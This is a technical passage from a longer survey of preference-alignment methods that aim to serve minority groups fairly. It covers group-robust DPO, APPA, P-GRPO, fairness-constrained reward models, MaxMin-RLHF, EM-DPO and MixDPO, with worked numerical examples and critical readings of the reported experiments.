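where $\Delta$ is the pair's DPO reward gap. The part after $\alpha_g$ is the same as in ordinary DPO. The new factor, $\alpha_g$, depends on the losses that the whole group has accumulated so far.

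Suppose two groups start with equal weights of 0.5, the step size is 1, and the developer uses each group's full average loss instead of sampling one pair. If the losses stay fixed at 0.4 and 0.9, the first update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.4}=1.49$ and $e^{0.9}=2.46$, giving 0.75 and 1.23. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.38 and 0.62.

| Updates | Weight of group with loss 0.4 | Weight of group with loss 0.9 |
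|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In real training the losses would change. Extra weight should reduce the second group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. If the second group's loss can't fall, its weight keeps growing until the other group has almost no weight.

Ramesh and colleagues also developed a variant, GR-IPO, based on Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). With only one label per pair, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the reward gap without limit, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

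$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\log\rho_\theta(x_g,y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(x_g,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, and the loss rises again if the model goes past it. If the developer trains only the last layer, the best parameters for any given weights are the exact solution to a weighted regression, so no gradient steps are needed.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges. After $T$ steps, the expected worst-group loss is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest possible value. The proof requires a convex loss, limits on the size of the loss and its gradient, and parameters confined to a bounded convex region. Training only the last layer can satisfy these conditions, but fine-tuning a whole language model does not. The guarantee applies to the loss on the training pairs when the parameters are averaged over all steps. It does not cover the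 final parameters or the loss on new pairs. The bound requires a number of steps proportional to $N/\min_g N_g$, which is 20 times as high when the smallest group supplies 1% of the pairs as when it supplies 20%.

### Results for synthetic groups and five countries

In the synthetic experiments, two groups with different reward functions chose between eight actions. The dataset had 300 pairs, and Ramesh and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. To make one group harder to learn, they had it compare actions that were close together, while the other group compared actions that were far apart.

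| Setting | Effect of inverse-size weights | Effect of group-robust training on worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20:80, same kind of comparisons | Correct most of the imbalance | Slightly lower than with inverse-size weights |
| Equal sizes, one group harder | None | Lower than with pooled training |
| Sizes 20:80, one group harder | Correct only for size | Clearly lower than with either alternative |

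Ramesh and colleagues also measured reward error, which is how much reward a group loses when the model picks an action for it. GR-IPO is trained to minimise worst-group loss. In two further settings, it had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, which they attribute to overfitting. GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error in those settings.

For a test with real opinions, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, on GlobalOpinionQA's survey answers from five countries.

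| Country | Data size | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 23% |
| Egypt | 570 | 22% |
| India | 376 | 15% |
| China | 309 | 12% |
| Japan | 712 | 28% |

For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and more even losses across countries than ordinary IPO. The paper shows these results only in plots. Judging by their scale, worst-group accuracy appears to have risen by several percentage points at most. The test did not include GR-DPO.

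The plots number the countries from 1 to 5, and groups 2 and 5 did worst. If the numbers follow the table's order, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, and Egypt had far more than India or China. Both groups already had low accuracy before preference fine-tuning, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model. Inverse-size weights would have hurt Japan by cutting its share of the influence from 28% to 20%. This is the best argument in the paper for setting weights by loss, although Ramesh and colleagues did not test inverse-size weights on Gemma.

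The evidence is still limited. A tenth of the data went to testing, which leaves about 57 pairs for Egypt and 71 for Japan, so accuracy in a single run has a margin of error of 10 or 11 points. The two methods also used different learning rates, which were reduced when average loss stopped improving for IPO and when worst-group loss stopped improving for GR-IPO. Some of the gain may come from this tuning rather than the group weights.

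The labels also leave out minority opinions within each country. If 45% of Egyptians chose one option and 40% another, the training data would record only the first as preferred. The experiment therefore tests whether a model that is given a country's name learns that country's most common opinion.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally difficult. It can also make the average or the best-served group worse off. They therefore suggest a compromise, with a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

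$$\mathcal{L}_\chi(\theta)=(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)+\chi\max_g\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

The fixed weights $\mu_g$ add up to 1 and can be equal, for example. A group's total weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g$. With two groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi=0.5$, each group's weight is at least 0.25. In the synthetic experiments, raising $\chi$ from 0 to 1 lowered worst-group loss and raised average loss. The paper leaves the choice of $\chi$ for a real application to future work.

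### Weights for every group at each step

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) introduces a method that keeps substantial weight on more of the groups. The method uses RLHF instead of DPO and lets groups keep their preference data private. A central server generates answers, each group scores them between 0 and 1, and the server combines the scores into one reward.

For each group, the server keeps a running average $h_g$ of past scores, made up of 80% of the old average and 20% of the newest score. The weights are

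$$\alpha_g=\frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/0.1\big)}$$

APPA gives two groups with average scores of 0.8 and 0.7 weights of 0.27 and 0.73, the same as after two updates in the example above. If the scores don't change, these weights don't either, because they depend on an average of past scores. In GR-DPO, the worse-off group's weight would keep rising towards 1, because the weights depend on a sum of past losses. APPA then combines the weighted scores as $\log\big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, where $r_g$ is group $g$'s score for the answer. It switches to a plain average once the groups' scores are almost equal.

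Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with averaging the scores and with using only the worst-off group's score. They trained three small models on two tasks: predicting how common each survey answer is, and ranking the answers. Their prompts refer to "a typical group" without naming one, so a single response has to serve every group. This makes their test closer to the original problem of conflicting preferences than Ramesh and colleagues' test is. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

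| Survey and task | Worst group: average / minimum / APPA | All groups: average / minimum / APPA |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, predicting shares | 0.812 / 0.808 / **0.843** | 0.839 / 0.834 / **0.861** |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking | 0.359 / 0.420 / **0.461** | 0.469 / 0.475 / **0.511** |
| OpinionQA, predicting shares | 0.823 / 0.828 / **0.842** | 0.860 / 0.858 / **0.872** |
| OpinionQA, ranking | 0.309 / 0.312 / **0.315** | **0.518** / 0.500 / 0.503 |

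The paper reports a gain of "up to 28%" over averaging, which matches the second row, but most of the other gains are much smaller. On the OpinionQA ranking task, the model scored 0.318 for its worst-off group before any of this training, slightly higher than it did afterwards. With the other two models, using only the minimum score served the worst-off group better than APPA did on that task.

The scores also depend on another model, PluralLLM, which predicts each group's answers because survey data is missing for many combinations of group and question. APPA learns to match those predictions, so if they are wrong for a small group, that group could score high and still be served poorly.

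### Comparing each reward with the group's own history

Another approach changes Group Relative Policy Optimization. The standard algorithm generates a set of answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each answer, which is its reward minus the average reward in the set, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare the reward with past rewards from the same preference group instead. Their method, P-GRPO, computes

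$$\tilde A=\frac{R-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

where $R$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards that preference group $g$ has produced so far.

They argue that the standard method gives a weaker training signal to groups that the model almost always or almost never satisfies. If answers are graded pass or fail and a fraction $\rho$ pass, the average size of the advantage is $2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which is 1.0 for a pass rate of 50% but 0.6 for 10% or 90%. This example does not support their method, because P-GRPO gives the same averages when $\mu_g=\rho$ and $\sigma_g=\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$.

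The methods do differ when sets of answers are small. Suppose the model satisfies a group 10% of the time and generates four answers per prompt. All four fail for 66% of prompts, and the model then learns nothing under the standard method because every advantage is zero. P-GRPO gives each failed answer an advantage of −0.33. If one answer passes, its advantage is 3.0 under P-GRPO and about 1.7 under the standard method, so rare successes for a badly served group affect training more under P-GRPO.

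The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick the film a user watched next. Wang and colleagues sorted the users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Standard method, applied within each cluster | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
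| P-GRPO, one cluster for everybody | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| P-GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

P-GRPO with ten clusters was more accurate than the standard method, but the gap between clusters narrowed by only 1.2 points. The gap narrowed more when everybody shared one history, so separate histories seem to have improved average accuracy but not equality. Gaps are also hard to compare across different numbers of clusters, because chance alone produces larger gaps when there are more clusters and each is smaller.

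Accurate group labels matter too. When Wang and colleagues replaced half of the cluster labels with random ones, accuracy fell to 74.3%, and when they replaced all of them it fell to 72.0%, about the same as the standard method. Predicting which film someone watches next is also quite different from learning which of two answers they prefer.

### Fairness constraints on the reward model

A developer can also require a reward model to treat groups alike. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add such constraints to the ordinary reward-model loss. For each group, they compute the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer that people preferred:

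$$q_g=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\;\big|\;\text{group } g\big]$$

Their version of demographic parity requires these averages to be nearly equal. During training, a penalty grows while a group's average is too far from a chosen reference group's. A second version applies the requirement separately to pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks incorrectly. A third applies it among people who share a characteristic, such as age, that may legitimately affect the answer.

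A reward model can predict every group's preferences as well as possible and still violate the equal-average constraint. Suppose one group prefers A with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.60, each on its own prompts, and the model predicts both probabilities exactly. Its average probability for the preferred answer is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$ for the first group and $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ for the second. These averages are unequal, although no model could predict either group better. One way to satisfy the constraint is to make worse predictions for the more consistent group. When the objective is to minimise worst-group loss, making worse predictions for other groups never improves it.

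Choi and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the trained reward model can violate the constraints. Part of this bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of preference pairs from the smallest group, so halving that part takes four times as many pairs.

They trained on PRISM but tested the models for stereotypes and toxic language. On BBQ, a set of questions that test whether models rely on stereotypes, demographic parity reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 on questions without enough information to answer. Accuracy on those questions fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. The tests did not measure whether minority groups got answers they preferred, and a model can avoid stereotypes about a group but still give its members answers they dislike.

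### Robustness to individual examples

Some versions of DPO with "robust" in their names don't use groups. They reweight or alter individual pairs to guard against errors or changes in the preference data, and two of them would treat a minority in opposite ways.

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), protects against wrong labels by giving less weight to pairs with high loss. Each pair's weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss and $\tau$ controls how strongly loss affects the weight. KL-DPO, from *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), gives pairs with high loss more weight, roughly in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, to prepare the model for a population unlike the training data.

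In the filtering example, the labels for B had much higher losses than the labels for A, and about a third of the labels for B were errors. With $\tau=1$, Dr. DPO would cut B's share of the weight from 14% to 2.6%, while KL-DPO would raise it to 50%, amplifying both the minority's preferences and the errors.

Extra weight for high-loss pairs need not help a minority at all. Consider 1,000 pairs of three kinds:

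| Pairs | Number | Loss on each | Share of weight under KL-DPO ($\tau=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct labels | 900 | 0.3 | 52% |
| Majority, wrong labels | 50 | 3.0 | 43% |
| Minority | 50 | 1.0 | 6% |

Nearly all the extra weight goes to the majority's mistakes, and the minority's share barely rises from 5%. Group DRO first averages the losses within each group. The averages are 0.44 for the majority and 1.0 for the minority, so it correctly prioritises the minority.

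In principle, KL-DPO could protect every group that makes up at least 5% of the data by keeping the loss low on every population within a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.05)\approx 3$ from the training data. But one such population consists entirely of the 50 wrong labels, so the model would have to fit those labels too.

Xu and colleagues' other method, Wasserstein DPO, is designed to handle small changes to the examples themselves. In practice, it penalises the model when a slight change in the input changes the loss sharply. This may help with reworded prompts, but it does not prioritise a group whose preferences the model has learned badly.

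### Noisy groups and small groups

The most serious objection to worst-group training is that it can put too much weight on a group whose loss is high only because its labels are inconsistent. In the earlier comparison of loss and regret, the inconsistent group had a loss of 0.67 and the consistent group had a loss of 0.40. If those losses stayed fixed, ten updates with a step size of 1 would put 94% of the weight on the inconsistent group. If the updates used regret instead of loss, they would put 88% of the weight on the consistent group, which the model could serve better than it does.

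Ramesh and colleagues' experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because their labels contain no such noise. In the synthetic data, the action with the higher reward is always labeled as preferred, and in the Gemma test, the country's most popular option is, however narrow its lead.

Reweighting by training loss can also fail for small groups. If a group supplies 20 preference pairs and training gives them half the total weight, a large model can memorise them. The group's training loss then falls and the method lowers its weight, even if the model does badly on new pairs from the same people.

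Strong regularisation and early stopping help, as they did for Sagawa and colleagues. A developer can also set the weights using held-out pairs, so that memorisation does not make a group's loss look low. That leaves fewer pairs for training, and a group's average loss is noisy when it has few held-out pairs. A smaller step size for the weights at least makes them respond more slowly to chance differences between small training batches.

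Sagawa and colleagues also suggest adding $C/\sqrt{N_g}$ to each group's loss, where the developer chooses $C$. With $C=1$, this adds 0.10 for a group with 100 pairs and 0.01 for a group with 10,000. Small groups then need a lower training loss to count as equally well served, because their performance usually drops more on new data. Without regularisation, however, the extra weight could only make the model memorise their pairs faster.

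The parameter $\chi$ limits the damage from both problems. With five groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi=0.5$, every group's weight stays between 10% and 60%, so a noisy group could still receive more than its share, but not all the weight.

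## Protecting groups that carry no label

Group-robust training requires a record of which group supplied each pair. Many datasets lack one, and demographic labels are a poor substitute because they predict individual preferences weakly. The group that needs protecting may also be one that nobody thought to record, such as people who dislike long answers. A developer can try to infer these unlabeled, or latent, groups from people's choices, or try to protect them without identifying their members.

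### Sorting people by their choices

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem for pooled training, proposed MaxMin-RLHF as a remedy. It begins by inferring groups with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting a model to each guess. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Two steps then repeat until the groups stop changing:

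1. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts all their choices together.
2. Retrain each reward model on the pairs from the people assigned to it.

If $\mathcal{D}_h$ is the set of pairs that person $h$ labelled and $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, the first step puts the person in group

$$\arg\max_u \prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w)-r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

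Because the probabilities multiply, evidence builds up quickly. Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.3. One comparison favours the first model by 2.7 to 1, and five favour it by about 135 to 1.

Few people choose that consistently, though. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority that chooses B over A 80% of the time on contested pairs, while the majority chooses B 30% of the time. The table shows how the assignment step would sort them even if both reward models had learned these probabilities exactly.

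| Contested pairs per person | Minority members sorted correctly | Majority members sorted into the minority | Majority's share of the "minority" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 77% |
| 5 | 94 of 100 | 147 of 900 | 61% |
| 20 | 99 of 100 | 5 of 900 | Under 5% |

With five pairs per person, most of the people inferred to be in the minority belong to the majority, and retraining on their choices would lower the minority model's probability of B from 0.80 to 0.71. The method cannot work on datasets with one label per person. Community Alignment suits it much better than PRISM because its annotators typically completed far more conversations each.

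Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a stronger version of this limit. If each person makes a single choice between two answers, no number of people is enough to identify the tastes in the population, even if rewards are a weighted sum of an answer's features. But a single choice among three answers from each person is enough.

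The third answer matters when, for example, half of a population likes long answers and the other half likes short ones just as strongly. Every pair of answers splits this population evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. When people choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, those who don't care about length choose each one a third of the time. In the divided population, only about 5% choose the medium answer if each person's reward changes by 3 points at each step in length.

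This result concerns which tastes exist and how common they are. Identifying a particular person's taste usually still takes several choices from that person.

### Training for whichever group is worst off

Once there is a reward model for each group, MaxMin-RLHF trains one language model to serve them all. In each round, the developer scores the language model's answers with every reward model and finds the group with the lowest average score. A reinforcement learning step then raises that group's reward, subject to the usual KL penalty. When another group has the lowest average, training switches to that group.

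This step can pick the wrong group, because preference pairs do not set a common zero point for different groups' rewards. If the minority's reward model happened to score every answer 5 points higher, training might never select the minority again.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open-weight language model, using three datasets, each with two groups of users whose tastes differed. GPT-4 simulated all the users, 40 per group, and 30 in each group supplied training data. The developer gave the algorithm the correct number of groups, and it sorted every user correctly after the fourth round. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won when judged by group A's tastes and then by group B's.

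| Training method | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, equal groups | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten times as many users in A | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

In the first dataset, group B's win rate was 15 points higher with max-min training than with a single reward trained on the 10:1 mixture. But the max-min model was trained on equal-sized groups, so much of that difference may come from having more of group B's data. Compared with a single reward also trained on equal-sized groups, max-min training raised group B's win rate by 8, 2 and 3 points and group A's by up to 2 points.

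All six differences favour max-min training, which is mildly encouraging, but with 50 prompts each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The test also leaves out the hardest case for the method, which is finding a small group among many more majority users and then learning that group's preferences from very few pairs.

### Sharing what the groups have in common

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with GPT-2 at different minority shares. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority supplied roughly 20% of the data. Below that, its reward model had too few pairs to learn from.

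Their remedy assumes that groups have some preferences in common. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate list of feature weights, $\phi_u$, for each group. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes the list as

$$\phi_u = \mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{w}_u$$

The columns of the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ represent traits that people may value, such as brevity or correctness, and everyone's pairs help to estimate them. Only $\mathbf{w}_u$, the importance of each trait to group $u$, is specific to the group. With 768 features and two traits, the minority's pairs determine two numbers instead of 768. The method requires known groups, though a developer could first infer them with Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm.

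The main tests again used simulated preferences. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In a school mathematics task, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correctness, but the majority gave the other 80% to brevity and the minority gave it to elaborate, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

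| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | – | – | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |
| Max-min training with the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

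SharedRep-RLHF helped most when the minority was smallest, which is the case it was designed for. In mathematics, it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority supplied 15% of the data. The groups valued mostly different things in that task, so the majority's pairs may have made the shared traits reflect brevity too much. The mathematics results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep-RLHF's score fell as the minority's share grew. The gain was small on ordinary dialogue from HH-RLHF.

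Mukherjee and colleagues also state a bound on the error in every group's reward model that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of the group's size. This bound can't hold in general, because it would apply even to a group that supplied no pairs, for which the data contain no information about $\mathbf{w}_u$. Other people's data can help the model learn what the traits are, but learning how much a small group values each trait still requires pairs from its own members.

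### Mixtures of language models

Chidambaram and colleagues skip the reward models and infer groups while training language models directly. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with $K$ copies of the same language model, one for each latent group. Instead of assigning each person to a single group, it computes the probability that person $h$ belongs to group $k$:

$$\gamma_{hk}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(j)}{\sum_{k'}\eta_{k'}\prod_j P_{k'}(j)}$$

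Here $P_k(j)$ is the probability that language model $k$ gives to the person's $j$-th choice, computed with the DPO formula, and $\eta_k$ is group $k$'s estimated share of the population. Each copy then trains on everyone's pairs, weighting person $h$'s pairs by $\gamma_{hk}$. The new estimate of $\eta_k$ is the average of $\gamma_{hk}$ over all people.

Suppose 10% of people belong to the minority, and the minority's model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.8, while the majority's model gives each 0.3. One choice raises the probability that the person belongs to the minority from 10% to 23%, and five raise it to 94%. Someone whose choices are ambiguous counts partly towards each group.

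A further stage combines the $K$ models into one for use when the user's group is unknown. It minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward the group gets from its own model minus the reward it gets from the combined model. The subtraction cancels the arbitrary zero of each group's reward scale, which avoids a problem in MaxMin-RLHF.

EM-DPO assumes that the prompts people label are unrelated to their preferences. This is reasonable when developers assign prompts at random, but PRISM's participants wrote their own. If religious people ask more questions about religion, the algorithm has to separate what they prefer from what they ask about. EM-DPO also trains and stores $K$ language models, which takes more compute and storage than a single model.

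Small groups are the easiest to miss when a developer infers a mixture. In the earlier example with 1,000 people and one choice each, nobody would have more than a 23% chance of belonging to the minority. A developer who then assigned everyone to their most likely group would conclude that the minority did not exist. Using the probabilities themselves avoids this if the two models are accurate, because the probabilities then average to the correct 10%, but the models are not accurate early in training.

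Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, provide some evidence of this bias from another field. They inferred three kinds of simulated stakeholder in the design of a chemical process, with true shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The estimated shares settled close to the true ones after about 20 rounds, but the estimate for the smallest group remained slightly too low. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning a minority's preferences from few comparisons. Their prior also shrinks groups that seem unnecessary, which could have contributed. A quarter of the population is a large minority, so the result gives little idea of how badly such methods would miss a group of 2%.

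The number of groups matters for the same reason. If a developer allows for two groups and the population has three, the smallest is likely to be merged with one of the others. Chidambaram and colleagues treat the number of groups, $K$, as a setting to tune, but tuning may not find the missing group either. If that group is 2% of people, predicting its preferences correctly adds very little to a score based on how well the models predict all the data.

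### Correcting DPO without sorting people

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) aim for the single language model that gives people the highest average reward. Anonymous comparisons are not enough to identify that model, but knowing which labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction.

Suppose half the population is indifferent between A and B, and the other half prefers A by 2 points. The average gap is then 1 point, and people choose A 69% of the time. Fitting ordinary DPO to that rate gives a gap of only 0.8 points, because the logistic function flattens as the gap grows.

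Now suppose each person makes the choice twice. About 51.3% choose A both times, whereas only 47.7% would if everyone had the same preferences. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is the variance in people's probabilities of choosing A. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic function gives the variance of their reward gaps, $V$. Corrected DPO then replaces the predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ with

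$$\sigma(\Delta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(\Delta)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha=1$, the estimated gap in this example is about 1.0, which is correct. In practice, nobody has to answer the same question twice. A model trained on pairs of different choices by the same person can estimate how often someone would choose A both times.

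With much richer data, in which a member of every group labels every pair, the average can be recovered exactly by discarding every pair on which the groups disagree. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. Two prefer A by 1.5 points and the third prefers B by 4 points, so B is better on average. A still wins 55% of the pooled labels, but B wins 73% of the unanimous votes because the third group hardly ever chooses A. Unanimous votes are rare, so the method would discard more than 95% of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss of the same general form as DPO's must discard the disagreements to recover the average.

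They tested the unanimous-vote method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on answers from HH-RLHF, with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they redrew the simulated votes for each pair until all three groups agreed, so the test did not measure the harm from discarding data. For real use, they suggest fitting a reward model to each group, averaging the scores, and relabelling the pairs before running DPO.

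Recovering the average reward protects a small group that cares a lot, but not one whose preferences are only as strong as everyone else's. Shirali and colleagues defend the average by proving that only weighted averages rank the answers the same way under every set of rewards consistent with people's choices, which rules out max-min and the weighted product. They acknowledge that a policymaker may still want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

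One of their own examples shows what is at stake. Three equally large groups choose between summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | Group C's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Ordinary DPO favours the medium summary, a choice that has been criticised as promoting mediocrity. But max-min would also choose it, because it is the only one of the three summaries that gives every group something.

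### Variation in the strength of preferences

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, also use no group labels, and their method works with anonymous data. In ordinary DPO, a single number $\beta$ determines how decisively people choose the answer with the higher reward. MixDPO treats $\beta$ as varying from one comparison to the next and learns its distribution during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\delta_\theta)\big]\Big],\qquad \delta_\theta=\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}$$

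The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4-Turbo preferred each model's answers to those the same model gave before preference fine-tuning. The two versions of MixDPO assume different shapes for the distribution of $\beta$.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | **62.3** |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | **67.9** |
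| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | **47.6** |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | **70.8** | 67.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | **71.7** | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | **73.8** | 54.9 |

The log-normal version never did worse than DPO and added only about 2% to the training time. The gamma version did best on PRISM but much worse than DPO on HH-RLHF. With Pythia-2.8B on PRISM, both versions also raised the average preference margin (the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers) across demographic groups. This margin can grow because a model becomes more confident, even if it doesn't rank more pairs correctly.

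MixDPO is less suited to protecting a minority than these results suggest. Since $\beta$ is always positive, everyone in the model leans towards the same answer and differs only in how strongly. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences and not their direction. A minority that prefers B when the majority prefers A does not fit this model, so the method is likely to treat the minority's labels as weak preferences for A that came out as B by chance.

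It can also give those labels less influence. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and the model strongly contradicts a label, with $\delta_\theta=-30$. The label then has about a sixth of the influence it would have in ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$. This is useful if the label is an error, but harmful if it is a minority's sincere choice.

### Raising the weight of high-loss examples

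A developer can instead give more weight to whatever the model currently predicts badly, in the hope that this includes any neglected group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues developed this approach in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) for services such as speech recognition, where companies often don't know their users' demographics. They were also concerned about a feedback loop in which users whom a model serves badly tend to leave, so their group supplies less data and the next model serves it even worse. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but one had almost no users left after 500 rounds of retraining.

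Their method minimises the worst average loss over all reweighted versions of the data within a certain distance of the original:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{Q}{P}-1\Big)^2\Big]\le r$$

$P$ is the distribution of the original data, $Q$ is a reweighted version, and $Q/P$ is the weight that each example receives. Examples whose loss is below a threshold get no weight, and above the threshold the weight rises in proportion to the excess. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha_{\min}$ of the data, and that fraction is no more than half, setting

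$$r=\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Big)^2$$

guarantees that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of the smallest group. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore lowers a ceiling on that group's loss, even though the developer never learns who is in it. For a group of 10%, $r$ is 81. Hashimoto and colleagues report that the method made minority users more satisfied with a text autocomplete system.

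The ceiling is useful only if it is close to the group's actual loss. As they point out, it is closer when loss varies much more between groups than within them. In preference data, loss often varies more within groups, because mistaken labels have such high losses. Those high losses are also why KL-DPO can amplify mistaken labels.

The filtering example, with its 10% minority and 5% error rate, shows how large the problem can be. It has 10,000 labels on contested pairs. We add 90,000 labels on pairs where both groups prefer the same answer, keeping the error rate and mix of people the same, and assume the reward model has learned the pooled probabilities.

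| Labels | Number | Loss on each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on agreed pairs | 4,500 | 3.00 |
| Minority's sincere labels for B | 950 | 1.97 |
| Majority's mistaken labels for B | 450 | 1.97 |
| Labels for A | 8,600 | 0.15 |
| Correct labels on agreed pairs | 85,500 | 0.05 |

Of the 5,900 labels with a loss above 1, 84% are errors. The minority's average loss over all its labels is 0.37, compared with 0.20 for the majority. But the worst tenth of the labels have an average loss of 1.69, so the worst-case loss is at least that high. Nearly half of the labels in that tenth are errors on pairs where the groups agree. Training to reduce the worst-case loss would therefore mostly teach the model to reproduce errors.

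This problem affects speech recognition less when the transcripts are accurate, because a high loss then usually means that the model recognized the speaker's words poorly.

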